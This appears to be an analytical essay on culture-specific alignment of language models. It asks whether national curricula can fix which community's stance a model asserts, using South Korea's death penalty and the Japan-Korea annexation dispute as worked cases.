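# Whose values a language model should reflect, and whether national curricula can settle it

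## Background: language models, cultures and national curricula

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask them for facts, but also for advice and judgement, such as whether to put a parent's wishes before a career, whether a country should admit more immigrants, or who was to blame for a war. Answers to such questions usually state or assume a position, and people disagree, both between and within societies, about which position is right. Culture-specific alignment is the attempt to adapt a model so that its answers fit the knowledge, norms and values of one cultural community. This requires an account of those norms and values, and one possible source is the national curriculum, the official document that states what pupils in a country are to learn. *From National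 Curricula to Cultural Awareness* (2026) describes a Korean dataset built from the national curriculum.

### Where a model's values come from

In *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a stance is the position an answer takes on a particular question: support, neutral or oppose. A model's value on a topic is the average of its stances over many questions about it, so the definition doesn't require the model to believe anything. "What is the current immigration rate?" calls only for a fact, whereas "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" calls for a stance. If the answers to fifty questions like the second average 60 per cent supportive of immigration, 30 per cent neutral and 10 per cent opposed, those three figures are the model's value on immigration.

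A language model acquires some of its values before anyone tries to shape them. It first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which is full of opinions. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found traces of this early training in ten reward models, which are programs that score candidate answers so that further training can favour the high scorers. Developers build reward models on existing language models, in these cases either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same data. The underlying models differed in the same way, even in versions with no further training.

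The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the finished model further on a smaller set of example questions and answers. It can quickly change the stances a model expresses. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete within the first tenth of training. The same model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task instructions, became more supportive of immigration. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. A later stage, in which the model trains on pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed stances little, because both answers in a pair took much the same stance in the standard datasets. It could change them considerably when the researchers built pairs whose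 stances differed.

A developer can also write down the values it wants a model to have. Anthropic trains its model Claude using such a document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model.

Last, a business that builds a product on a model can give it instructions at the time of use, and so can the person typing. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers the company's own rules and the instructions of developers and users. Instructions cost little and anyone can withdraw them, whereas fine-tuning is expensive, harder to undo, and can make later instructions less effective. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism.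 They trained only on multiple-choice questions and left out the topics of work and family, but the trained side still came to dominate on those topics and in free-form answers. More surprisingly, an explicit instruction to answer from the other side became less and less effective. Refusal explained only a small part of this. It happened mostly because the models no longer correctly identified which answer belonged to the other side, and extra training on that identification task alone restored much of what they had lost.

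The experiment is deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many aims. Still, it is relevant to any plan to fine-tune a model on a single country's official view. Such fine-tuning may not only change the model's default view but also make it harder for users to get a different one when they ask.

### Why anyone wants to adapt a model

The plainest reason to adapt a model is that it otherwise often gives people another country's answer. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in twelve languages, without naming a country. In languages other than English, about half of the replies included the American answer, compared with the 26 per cent expected by coincidence. It usually appeared beside a correct local answer, but in 6.5 per cent of replies it replaced the local answer. Models with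 instruction tuning, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, favoured American answers more than their untuned counterparts did.

Values have no answer key, so researchers compare models' answers with people's answers to surveys. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2024) is the best-known comparison. The researchers asked five of OpenAI's GPT models ten standard survey questions, on matters like trust, religion, abortion and national pride, and placed the answers on a map of 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress well-being and tolerance, and the other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models were near the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. GPT-4o,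 for example, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

That result covered only one company's models, but models made elsewhere mostly lean the same way. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of survey respondents from the two countries. Both groups of models answered more like the Americans. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling the model it was a Chinese national, reduced the lean only slightly. This is more striking because, according to the same paper, the Chinese government requires domestic models to embed socialist values.

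The lean also appears in the advice models give. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three leading models ten personal dilemmas framed for users from ten countries, and had two other models score the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local survey answers would predict. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than survey answers would predict. These figures deserve some caution because the benchmark is rough. For instance, the study compares advice about an arranged marriage with a survey item on attitudes to divorce.

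*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) finds that such a lean can be measured only roughly. The study repeated the map exercise with twelve models from several parts of the world. All ten models that gave enough answers to place, including the Chinese ones, fell in the self-expression half. But changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, which is as far as some countries lie from one another. In 49 of 117 pairings of a model with a question, answers varied more because of rewording and chance than they did between models. The questions were also all in English. The evidence therefore supports the general direction of the lean well, but gives little support to a claim that some model "is" Dutch or Finnish. The newest model in any of these comparisons dates from early 2026, and later ones may differ.

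Instructions can reduce a model's cultural lean without retraining, but they work unevenly. Tao and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to answer as a person from Jordan cut its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, while the same instruction for Finland raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four more recent models on 101 survey questions. Writing in a country's language, with no other instruction, left three of the four slightly further from the people surveyed in that language. Asking the models to predict how someone from the country would answer worked best overall, but most of the gap remained. For GPT-5.4, the average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. Results were worse for professional opinion. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across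 Fifty-Five Countries* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) found that most models understated the differences between countries, and that naming the country did little to correct this.

Concerns about a model's cultural lean go beyond survey scores. Someone who drafts letters with a model may send out opinions that are not quite their own, and these small nudges could add up across a population. Governments also have an interest in sovereign AI, meaning systems that a country builds or adapts to serve its own language, laws and aims. None of this shows that a model ought to match a national average. A model's distance from a country on a cultural map is a fault only if that country's people should govern the model's answers.

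### Culture, state, language, ethnicity, citizenship

Research on language models seldom defines culture, as *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) points out, and instead uses stand-ins such as region or language. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) do define a culture, as the way of life that a group shares and that sets it apart from other groups, from food and clothing to beliefs and customs. They then sort cultures by country because the survey data are organized that way.

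Nation-state, language, ethnicity and citizenship are all used as stand-ins for culture, but they are different things. A nation-state is a government that controls a territory and claims to act for one people. Many peoples may speak the same language; French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. Ethnicity is membership of a people through descent and shared history, and citizenship is a legal status that a state grants.

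Suppose an ethnically Korean woman from Yanbian, the Korean autonomous prefecture in north-eastern China, now works in Seoul. She grew up speaking Korean, but she is a Chinese citizen and her school taught the Chinese curriculum. She asks a model, in Korean, how people ought to remember the Korean War. Korean is the language of two states, North and South, whose governments give opposite accounts of who started the war. China officially commemorates it as a war of resistance to American aggression. Her ethnicity does not identify any one government, and her culture includes what her grandparents told her at home, which no ministry has recorded. A developer who says the model should answer "from the Korean perspective" has not yet specified whether that means the perspective of her language, citizenship, ethnicity or culture.

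### What a national curriculum is

A national curriculum sets out what pupils should learn in each subject at each stage. It is often organised into learning outcomes, each of which combines an objective with the criterion for having achieved it. Curricula also include values explicitly. The OECD's comparative study *Embedding Values and Attitudes in Curriculum* reports that more than a third of the school systems it covers have a separate subject for moral, ethical or citizenship education. Others spread values across subjects. Singapore's mathematics syllabus, for example, suggests that pupils calculate their body mass index and then discuss obesity.

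The curriculum is distinct from what is later made from it, though the two are easily confused. A textbook is one interpretation of the curriculum, expanded into chapters, pictures and exercises. Its author has to choose examples that the curriculum doesn't specify. Some states write the textbooks themselves, as Turkey's ministry does, and others approve what publishers submit.

Lessons can also differ from the curriculum, because teachers decide what to stress and what to cover quickly. India's curriculum affirms the equality of girls and boys, but the OECD reports that some teachers still discriminate against girls in science. In Ireland, most primary schools are faith-based and have a constitutional right to uphold their own ethos, which may differ from the state's.

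What pupils come to believe is different again, because parents, friends and phones also influence them. Both Chile and Ireland told the OECD that social media work against the values their schools try to teach. A curriculum is therefore good evidence of what a state wants its pupils to learn, much weaker evidence of what teachers say, and weaker still of what adults think. As a result, a model fitted to a curriculum and a model fitted to an opinion survey could give different answers about the same country.

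Countries make curricula in different ways, but the process often starts with a political mandate. In Norway's recent renewal, parliament first agreed on the overall framework, teachers and other professionals contributed throughout, and anyone interested could comment at several hearings. The finished subject curricula have the force of regulations. Ireland negotiates early through bodies that represent the main parties in education, while India has used expert committees and an open call for comments from citizens and organisations. Typically, a ministry or its agency revises the draft after consultation, a minister or council approves it, and publishers and schools then have a year or more to prepare.

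A curriculum can come under pressure at any of these points. Political groups in Brazil regularly lobby for laws that would put particular religious or political values into schools, and there were also disputes over South Korea's 2022 curriculum. The OECD says that countries embedding values in a curriculum have had to ask both which values and whose values to include.

Anyone adapting a language model to a culture faces the same question of whose stance its answers on contested topics should follow. Whether the official curriculum can settle this depends on how much authority it gains from being written by experts and approved by a public body, and over whom it has that authority.

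## Reporting a community's view and adopting it

A language model could "reflect" a culture's values in at least three ways. It could report a community's views, fit its tone and advice to the community's norms, or assert the community's stance as its own. Research often fails to distinguish between them. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) collects definitions of cultural alignment from the literature. Some require a model to mirror a group's beliefs and values, while others require it to know facts, such as where in Singapore the Merlion statue stands. The paper's own account puts more weight on formality, hierarchy and respect. A model could meet any one of these requirements and fail the others, and an argument for one may not support the rest.

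### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a woman in Seoul asks a model whether South Korea should keep the death penalty. An answer that reports might read:

> South Korea still has the death penalty in law but has executed no one since December 1997. In polls, most people want to keep it. The National Human Rights Commission favours abolition, and the Constitutional Court has yet to rule on the latest challenge.

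She adds that the subject always comes up with her father-in-law over the autumn holiday, and that they disagree. An answer that fits Korean norms about speaking to elders might read:

> You could start by asking him what he thinks and why. If you then mention what the victims' families have gone through before you explain your own doubts, he is less likely to feel that you are correcting him.

An answer that asserts might read:

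> Yes, South Korea should keep the death penalty. For the worst murders, no lesser punishment does justice to the victims and their families.

An answer that only reports what Koreans think about the death penalty is true or false. To justify it, a developer needs good evidence of their views and must select from that evidence fairly. Whether the majority is right doesn't matter, and someone who detests capital punishment could write the same answer. Selecting fairly is harder than it looks, because the country is divided and "Koreans support the death penalty" describes it poorly. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that researchers who evaluate AI models should record distributions of values rather than single verdicts, and the advice seems just as good for a model describing a population.

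Fitting an answer to a culture is justified because it helps this particular user, so the justification depends on facts about her. Orlowski and colleagues borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, in which a twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but only the wink is a message. They argue that an answer likewise fits a culture only in relation to the cues in a user's request, so cultural alignment is a property of individual interactions and never of a model as a whole. That seems right for tone and advice. It also means that knowing a norm doesn't settle whether to follow it. If the woman had asked how to stop deferring to her father-in-law, the tactful answer above would be a bad one, however well it matches Korean manners.

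Of the three, asserting a view needs the most justification. "Most Koreans want to keep the death penalty" can be true while "South Korea should keep the death penalty" is false, so even an accurate survey is not enough to justify asserting the second. A developer seems to have two ways to justify it. One is to argue that the stance is correct, but then it matters little that Koreans hold it, and the model should give the same answer about any country in similar circumstances. The other is to argue that some body has the authority to settle what the model tells these users, whether or not that body is right. Anyone who takes a model's stance from a national curriculum because experts wrote it and a public authority approved it is relying at least partly on this second argument.

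Reporting a view can easily turn into asserting it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a meat-eater who sees nothing wrong with a dish but tells a vegetarian friend at dinner not to eat it because it contains meat. The sentence has the form of plain advice, but both people understand it as spoken from the vegetarian's point of view. A model's "in Korea one should..." can work the same way if the user knows whose point of view it is. If the training examples leave out the words that mark the point of view, the model learns to assert what its developer may have meant it only to report. One-sided training can also damage a model's reporting. In the experiment by Dierking and colleagues, models fine-tuned towards one side of a cultural disagreement became worse at identifying the other side's answer when a user asked for it.

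### What South Korea's position is

All of this assumes that there is a Korean stance to report or assert. The law, taken alone, suggests that there is. Lee's *Constitutional Court upholds harsher penalties for killing parents* (2026), in the Korea Herald, reports that murder carries the death penalty, life imprisonment or at least five years in prison. For killing a parent or another direct ascendant, the minimum rises to seven years. The Constitutional Court upheld that difference by eight votes to one in October 2026, but the case did not address the death penalty itself.

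The court is much more divided on the penalty itself. It upheld capital punishment by 7 to 2 in 1996 but by only 5 to 4 in 2010, according to *International Human Rights Groups Oppose the Death Penalty* (2026), a statement by ADPAN, a network that campaigns against executions in Asia. Two justices in the 2010 majority called on the legislature to change or abolish the penalty, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court (barely) upholds the death penalty*. So six of the nine justices, including the four dissenters, were unwilling to leave the law as it stood. A third challenge dates from 2019. The court held a hearing in 2022 but has still not ruled, according to 이 (2026), in the Korean news report *韓 사형제 폐지로 가나* ("Is South Korea heading for abolition of the death penalty?"). The tenth bill to abolish the penalty is before the current parliament, but the responsible committee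 has never discussed it.

The state has not executed anyone since 30 December 1997, but 56 people remain on death row, according to Park's *After interviewing 42 death row inmates, researcher believes capital punishment should end* (2026). Most of the inmates now believe that executions will not resume. Prosecutors still ask for the death penalty, however. In October 2026 a special counsel sought it for former president Yoon Suk Yeol, who was appealing against a life sentence over his attempt to impose martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

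Different parts of the state also take different positions. The Asia Business Daily's *Beyond the 'Death Penalty Moratorium'... Is 'Complete Abolition' Possible After 24 Years?* reports that in December 2020 South Korea voted for the first time for a United Nations resolution calling for a moratorium on executions. But the Minister of Justice had supported the death penalty in opinions to the Constitutional Court, and in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Letter to South Korean President Lee Jae Myung* (2025), campaigners asked for a new opinion. The National Human Rights Commission, a state body, has favoured abolition since 2005. Its chair, Ahn Chang-ho, defended the death penalty in 2012, but in October 2026 he urged the government and parliament to consider how to abolish it.

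Polls frequently show popular support for keeping the death penalty (Death Penalty News, 2023). In a Gallup Korea survey of 1,000 adults in 2022, about 69 per cent wanted to keep it and 23 per cent wanted to abolish it. But support depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2018 survey for the Human Rights Commission, about four in five respondents wanted to keep the penalty, but around two thirds would accept abolition if another punishment took its place.

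This makes the current debate about life imprisonment without parole hard to interpret. President Lee Jae Myung called for the sentence to be introduced swiftly on 1 December 2026, the day after a fatal stabbing at a school, according to The Korea Times' *Lee calls for introduction of life imprisonment without parole for serious crimes* (2026). He was plainly asking for harsher punishment, but the sentence could also be the alternative that would make abolishing the death penalty acceptable. When an earlier government proposed something similar in 2023, the body that administers the courts objected that any such discussion should start from the premise of abolishing the death penalty, according to La Vie Zine's *Korea Weighs Life Without Parole for Violent Offenders* (2026).

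Other polls are easy to mistake for measures of support for the death penalty. Hankook Research's *범죄 처벌 수준 강화 필요 93%* (2025) found that 93 per cent of Koreans wanted tougher punishment for crime, but people can want longer sentences while opposing executions. Blue Roof Politics' *The People Want Death Penalty for Yoon Suk-yeol* describes a Gallup Korea poll in which 39 per cent thought Yoon's life sentence too light and 29 per cent thought it right. Respondents were judging one man's case, in a country where a death sentence in effect means life in prison.

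An answer that reports Korean views can include all of this if it is somewhat longer, but an answer that asserts a view has to choose among several that could each be taken for "the Korean view". An answer based on the statute or the polls will favor keeping the penalty, one based on the Human Rights Commission's position will oppose it, and one based on practice might defend the odd arrangement of having the penalty and never using it.

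### What makes a topic contested

Models should sometimes answer a question themselves instead of reporting what various groups think. If someone asks whether smoking causes cancer, for example, the model should say that it does. A developer therefore has to decide which questions call for an answer and which call for an account of the disagreement, and AI companies have to draw the same line in their rules on objectivity. Philosophers of education have debated the same issue for decades, arguing about when teachers should steer pupils towards a view and when they should set out several views as impartially as possible and leave pupils to judge.

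Under the behavioural test, a question is contested if significant numbers of people disagree about it. The great advantage of this test is that anyone can check whether they do. The main objection is that people disagree for bad reasons as well as good ones, so a determined enough group could make the safety of vaccines contested just by denying it. The test also fails in the opposite direction, because slavery would count as uncontested in a society where nobody questioned it.

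In reply, defenders can tighten the test by counting only informed people or, as Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy suggest in *The Political Classroom* (2015), by looking for issues under active dispute in courts, legislatures, elections and political movements. A usable definition of a contested topic is then a question on which informed members of a society disagree about what is right or how to judge events. South Korea's death penalty clearly meets this definition. But somebody has to decide who is informed, which is partly a judgement about the quality of their reasons, and the problem about slavery remains.

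The epistemic test judges whether a question is controversial solely by the quality of the reasons for the competing views. Robert Dearden, a British philosopher of education, proposed in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum* (1981) that a matter is controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Michael Hand defended the proposal in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). Hand holds that the central aim of education is to make pupils able and inclined to think rationally. A teacher who presents a settled question as open teaches pupils to disregard decisive evidence, while the opposite mistake teaches them to believe more than the evidence supports.

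Critics ask who decides what is reasonable, since people on each side of a moral dispute often think the other side has no good arguments. Hand, for instance, has argued that teachers should not present the moral status of homosexuality as controversial, because the arguments that it is wrong fail. Many people would call that taking sides. The reply is that schools can't avoid such judgements. They teach evolution because the evidence supports it, even though some parents object, and when a judgement is hard, counting how many people hold each view doesn't make it more accurate.

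This reply is convincing for evolution but less helpful for the death penalty. Part of that dispute is factual. Kim Dae-keun, the researcher who interviewed the 42 death row inmates, told Park that the penalty has little or no deterrent effect, partly because most of them knew about it and committed their crimes anyway. But people on death row are by definition those whom the penalty failed to deter, so interviews with them can't show how many others it deterred. In 2012 the US National Research Council reviewed the statistical studies and concluded that they don't show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on murder rates. Even if someone settled that question, people could still reasonably disagree about whether some murderers deserve to die and how much weight to give to the risk of executing an innocent person. The epistemic test therefore probably leaves the death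 penalty an open question, although a convinced abolitionist will deny that it is open.

The political test is based on what a public authority is entitled to promote. It counts a moral question as contested if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal basic rights, leave it open. A state school may teach that racial discrimination is wrong, however many racists there are, because discrimination is incompatible with equal citizenship, but it may not teach that eating meat is wrong. Hand's main objection is that good arguments can settle a question that public values leave open, and a teacher who presents such a question as open misleads the pupils. Defenders can reply that the test is meant to limit the state, not to determine which moral views are true. Citizens can argue that a question has a right answer without wanting a ministry to enforce it. The reply applies well to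 a language model that a government commissions for its own citizens, and less obviously to one that a private company sells.

On the death penalty, public values themselves conflict. *Punishment Must Not Violate Right to Life*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that at the South Korean Constitutional Court's 2022 hearing, one side argued from the right to life and the other argued that the state may restrict that right for a significant public interest. The judges, whose job is to interpret the country's public values, split five to four the last time they ruled on the penalty. If they strike it down next year, the political test might close the question immediately, even though nobody would have found a new argument. The political test also gives different results in different countries. Germany's constitution abolishes the death penalty outright, so the question may be closed there and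 open in South Korea. Under the epistemic test, the two countries could differ in this way only if the evidence or circumstances differed.

Few AI researchers have adopted an explicit test of this kind, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do so in *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*. Their benchmark contains 4,750 questions with answers in 14 languages, and human annotators first label each issue "consensus" or "pluralism". On a consensus issue an answer must hold firmly to the correct values, while on a pluralism issue it must not omit viewpoints or push a single opinion. The label can therefore determine whether a one-sided answer is required or forbidden. An issue counts as consensus if it has a broad legal foundation, scientific certainty or an ethical convention behind it, so meeting any one of the political, epistemic and behavioural tests is roughly enough. South Korea's death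 penalty has a legal foundation but neither scientific certainty nor an ethical convention behind it, and the definition doesn't make clear which label it should get.

### The Beutelsbach Consensus

Germany has a working rule for political education that predates most of this philosophy. The country's left and right fought bitterly over the subject in the 1970s, and in 1976 the civic education agency of the state of Baden-Württemberg invited educationists from both camps to a conference in Beutelsbach. One participant, Hans-Georg Wehling, afterwards wrote down what they seemed to agree on. Nobody voted on the text, but German teachers still treat it as their professional standard. It has three principles. Teachers must not overwhelm pupils with an opinion and so prevent them from forming their own. Teachers must also present whatever is disputed in scholarship and politics as disputed. Pupils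 must learn to analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and to look for ways to influence it.

The rule about disputed matters is a behavioural test, but it limits whose disagreement counts, so a lone crank can't make a matter disputed. It doesn't cover cases where politicians dispute something that scholars have settled, as some do with the human causes of climate change. A sensible reading is to go by scholarly opinion on whether the facts are disputed and by political debate on whether the choice of policy is open.

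A different difficulty arose in 2018, when the Hamburg branch of the far-right party AfD set up an online portal for reporting teachers it thought had broken the duty of neutrality. Defenders of the consensus answered that it had never required neutrality about human dignity or the other basic values of the constitution. In effect, they added the political test as a minimum requirement, so that teachers present disputes as disputes within limits set by the constitution.

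The reasons behind the consensus apply only partly to language models. Pupils are young, they have to attend, and the teacher marks their work, whereas an adult using a model can stop at any time. But a pupil meets many teachers with different opinions, while a widely used model may give the same answer to millions of people.

A curriculum may require pupils to discuss a question without giving a stance for a model to copy. South Korea's 2015 national curriculum does this with the death penalty. A learning outcome for the upper-secondary subject Life and Ethics requires pupils to be able to "criticise or justify" the penalty from the standpoint of corrective justice, the branch of ethics concerned with fair punishment and redress. Pupils can meet this criterion by arguing well for either abolishing or keeping the penalty.

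A developer could train a model to set out the best case on each side, as the pupil has to do. The curriculum supports that, but the result is closer to reporting views than to asserting one. If the developer wants the model to assert a Korean stance, that stance has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a textbook's choice of examples or whoever writes the training answers, and the curriculum's authority doesn't extend to either.

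The curriculum does take a more limited position by treating the question as open. Someone who believes every execution violates the right to life will object to that too, much as most people would object to a lesson that invited pupils to criticise or justify torture.

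## Which community's stance should govern an answer

A developer who wants a model to assert a stance because some group is entitled to settle the matter has to say which group. It could be the community the user identifies with, the state the user is in, the speakers of the language in use, the organisation that deploys the model, the company that built it, or humanity at large. Most of these coincide for a Korean citizen in Seoul who writes in Korean to a Korean company's model, but they differ for many other people.

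### A pupil in Osaka

An eighteen-year-old in Osaka who belongs to Japan's Korean minority might use an app from her school to ask an American company's model, in Japanese, whether Japan's annexation of Korea in 1910 was lawful. Her great-grandparents moved to Japan while it ruled Korea, between 1910 and 1945. In 1952 the Japanese government declared that Koreans living in Japan were no longer Japanese nationals, and her family later took South Korean nationality. She was born in Japan and is a permanent resident but cannot vote there, and her Japanese is far better than her Korean.

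South Korea and Japan have never agreed on whether the annexation treaty was valid. South Korea holds that it was void from the start, because Japan imposed it by force. Japan holds that it was valid at the time and lapsed later. When the two governments established relations in 1965, they agreed only that the treaty was "already null and void", which each could read as consistent with its own position.

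| Whose stance governs | What the pupil hears |
| --- | --- |
| The community she identifies with | Unlawful, if she thinks of herself as Korean. If she thinks of herself as both Korean and Japanese, the rule gives no answer |
| The state where she is | Lawful at the time |
| Speakers of Japanese | Whatever most people in Japan think, since nearly all speakers of Japanese live there |
| The school that provides the app | Probably something close to the government's position if it is a Japanese public school, and "unlawful" if it is one of Japan's Korean schools |
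| The company that built the model | Whatever the company prefers, most likely a summary of the dispute |
| Humanity at large | Nothing definite, because most people have no view on the treaty |

A model that only reported the dispute would avoid most of this, and that may well be the best answer to her question. But it would still have to choose its words, because Japanese writers usually call the event *heigō* ("annexation" or "merger"), while South Koreans commonly call the years that followed "the period of forcible occupation".

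### The user's people, country and language

The best argument for following the community a user identifies with is that she knows better than any developer which community that is. Following it also fits how people acquire their values. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that people hold the detailed morality of their own culture and don't easily notice which parts of it other cultures share. It rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal for AI to discover.

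But a model seldom knows how a user identifies. If a developer lets it guess from her surname, it may stereotype her, and telling it outright may not help much. According to *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), labels for a person's background change a model's moral decisions substantially more than those backgrounds change real people's decisions, especially when the label is political. The rule works worst for someone who identifies strongly with a group that treats her badly. If a woman in a strict religious community asks whether she must go back to a husband who beats her, the model would tell her what the community thinks.

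The state has a different kind of claim, because its laws bind everyone in its territory, whatever their ancestry, and residents have to settle some questions together, such as how much tax to pay. In a democracy, voters can also remove a government whose answer they reject. Any case for grounding a model in a national curriculum draws on this argument. *From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* adds that the method suits South Korea because the country's borders closely match those of its culture. But some peoples have no state, and the pupil is a South Korean national who has never lived in South Korea and can't vote in the country where she does live.

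A state's right to make laws doesn't include the right to settle who was to blame for something. Its claim is weakest when it is a party to the dispute, as Japan and South Korea are here, because a party shouldn't judge its own case. Going by location also gives absurd results. A tourist from Seoul who asked the pupil's question in Osaka would get Japan's answer, then get South Korea's after returning home.

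Language is the one thing a model always knows about a user. But using a community's language mostly doesn't lead current models to reflect its morality, even though words such as "duty" and "fair" carry the habits of the people who use them. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 openly available models on moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Changing the language changed the verdicts, but didn't reliably bring them closer to the morality of its speakers. In one of the four sets of dilemmas, speakers of each language had supplied the judgments that counted as correct. The models matched the English speakers best, with an accuracy score of 0.75 out of 1, compared with 0.62 for Chinese, 0.47 for Arabic and 0.32 for Hindi. The best-performing model also explained its verdicts mainly by weighing outcomes in every language except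 Hindi.

Better training data might fix that, but speakers of one language would still disagree. In 2010 more than two hundred Korean and Japanese intellectuals, about half of them Japanese, signed a joint statement declaring the annexation treaty void. A user's compatriots can also be a minority of the people who speak the language. An Irish user who asks in English whether Britain was to blame for the famine of the 1840s would get a stance set by Americans, Indians and the British, who greatly outnumber the Irish among English speakers.

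### The school, the company and humanity

An organisation that deploys a model usually knows its users and has to answer to them. Few would object if a Catholic charity's assistant followed Catholic teaching, provided that users knew whose assistant it was and could go elsewhere. In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues ask the model to respect the right of operators, the businesses that build on it, to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. In the pupil's case, one could argue that her parents chose the school. But she has little choice about the app, and a neighbour with the same family history might get the opposite answer at a different school. Deferring to the organisation works worst when it has a stake in the answer, as when a warehouse worker asks an employer's app whether to join a union.

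The company that built the model is in a stronger position than any of the others because it decides how far they can influence the model. Askell and colleagues rank broad safety and broad ethics above the company's more specific guidelines, and those guidelines above helpfulness to operators and users. One argument for letting the company set the stance is that someone has to supply a default. Another is that a company can publish its rules and take the blame for them, which a group such as Japanese speakers can't. But nobody elected the company, and *Positive Alignment* (2026) warns that a large AI system built on a single moral doctrine reproduces one culture's dominance at scale. The company is also the wrong judge of questions about itself, such as whether governments should break up the biggest AI developers.

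Humanity at large is the obvious alternative for a product used worldwide, since this choice gives no weight to where anyone was born. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", which means roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody knows how to work that out, and people already agree on little. *A theory of appropriateness* points out that even the aim of stopping powerful AI from killing everyone is controversial. Following the global majority would give definite answers, but some of them would be bad. For example, two men in Amsterdam might ask whether they should be able to marry. Dutch law has let them do so since 2001, but most of the world's people live in countries that don't allow it, and it is hard to see why those people's opinions should count against the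 couple.

None of these works as a general rule. A developer might do better to let the kind of question decide. The state's position would govern questions about what the law requires, the user's own commitments would govern advice about her life, and no official position would govern disputes between states. That seems sensible, but in practice the developer will have to sort the questions, and many fit more than one category. Whether to become a Japanese citizen is both a legal and a personal question, and for a Korean family in Osaka it is also a historical one.

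### Belonging to several groups at once

Moral relativism seems to offer a simpler answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised June 2026) defines the main version as the view that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. If that is right, a model that follows the norms of a user's group gives her answers that are true as well as tactful.

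Suppose the pupil asks whether it would be wrong to take Japanese citizenship against her grandmother's wishes. It might be wrong by her family's norms, while by her classmates' norms the choice is hers alone. She belongs to both groups, so "follow the group's norms" gives her two answers. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone whose religion and nation hold opposite views on abortion. People belong to groups by culture, religion, territory, ethnicity and gender, and there is no objective way to tell which group determines whether a moral judgment is true. Choosing the group is itself a moral decision, so the relativist has to make a moral judgment before applying the theory.

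Relativists also differ over whose group matters. Most are appraiser relativists, who hold that people should judge by their own group's standards. Agent relativists apply the standards of the people being judged. An agent relativist would judge the annexation by the standards of the officials of 1910, who lived among empires that did much the same. An appraiser relativist would use the standards of whoever makes the judgment, which is awkward when a language model makes it, because a program is not a member of any group. Its standards would have to come from the user or the company, so the developer would still have to decide whose values the model should reflect.

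David Wong, a leading defender of relativism, has experienced the problem himself. In *Moral Relativism and Pluralism*, he describes growing up Chinese American in the Midwest with a mother who thought that fulfilling one's responsibilities, above all to family, mattered more than happiness. Half of him agreed with her, and the other half wanted to be free to pursue happiness. In his moderate version of relativism, more than one morality can be true, but human nature and the purposes of morality limit which ones. For example, a morality must support cooperation, let individuals flourish, and include some norm of returning good for good. Within those limits, a group's own priorities determine what is true for its members.

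In a review of Wong's earlier book *Natural Moralities* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Christopher Gowans tests this on a small number of Confucian families in the mostly individualistic United States. If American society's norms determine moral truth, the families are mistaken simply because they are outnumbered. Gowans thinks Wong would reply that they also belong to the Confucian tradition, and are right by its norms. But the two groups' values conflict, and Gowans finds nothing in the book that explains which group prevails. A relativist could instead say that each person's own mixture of loyalties determines what is true for her. That comes close to making whatever she sincerely believes correct, and a model built on it could only repeat the pupil's own views to her. It also gives up the shared standards that made relativism attractive.

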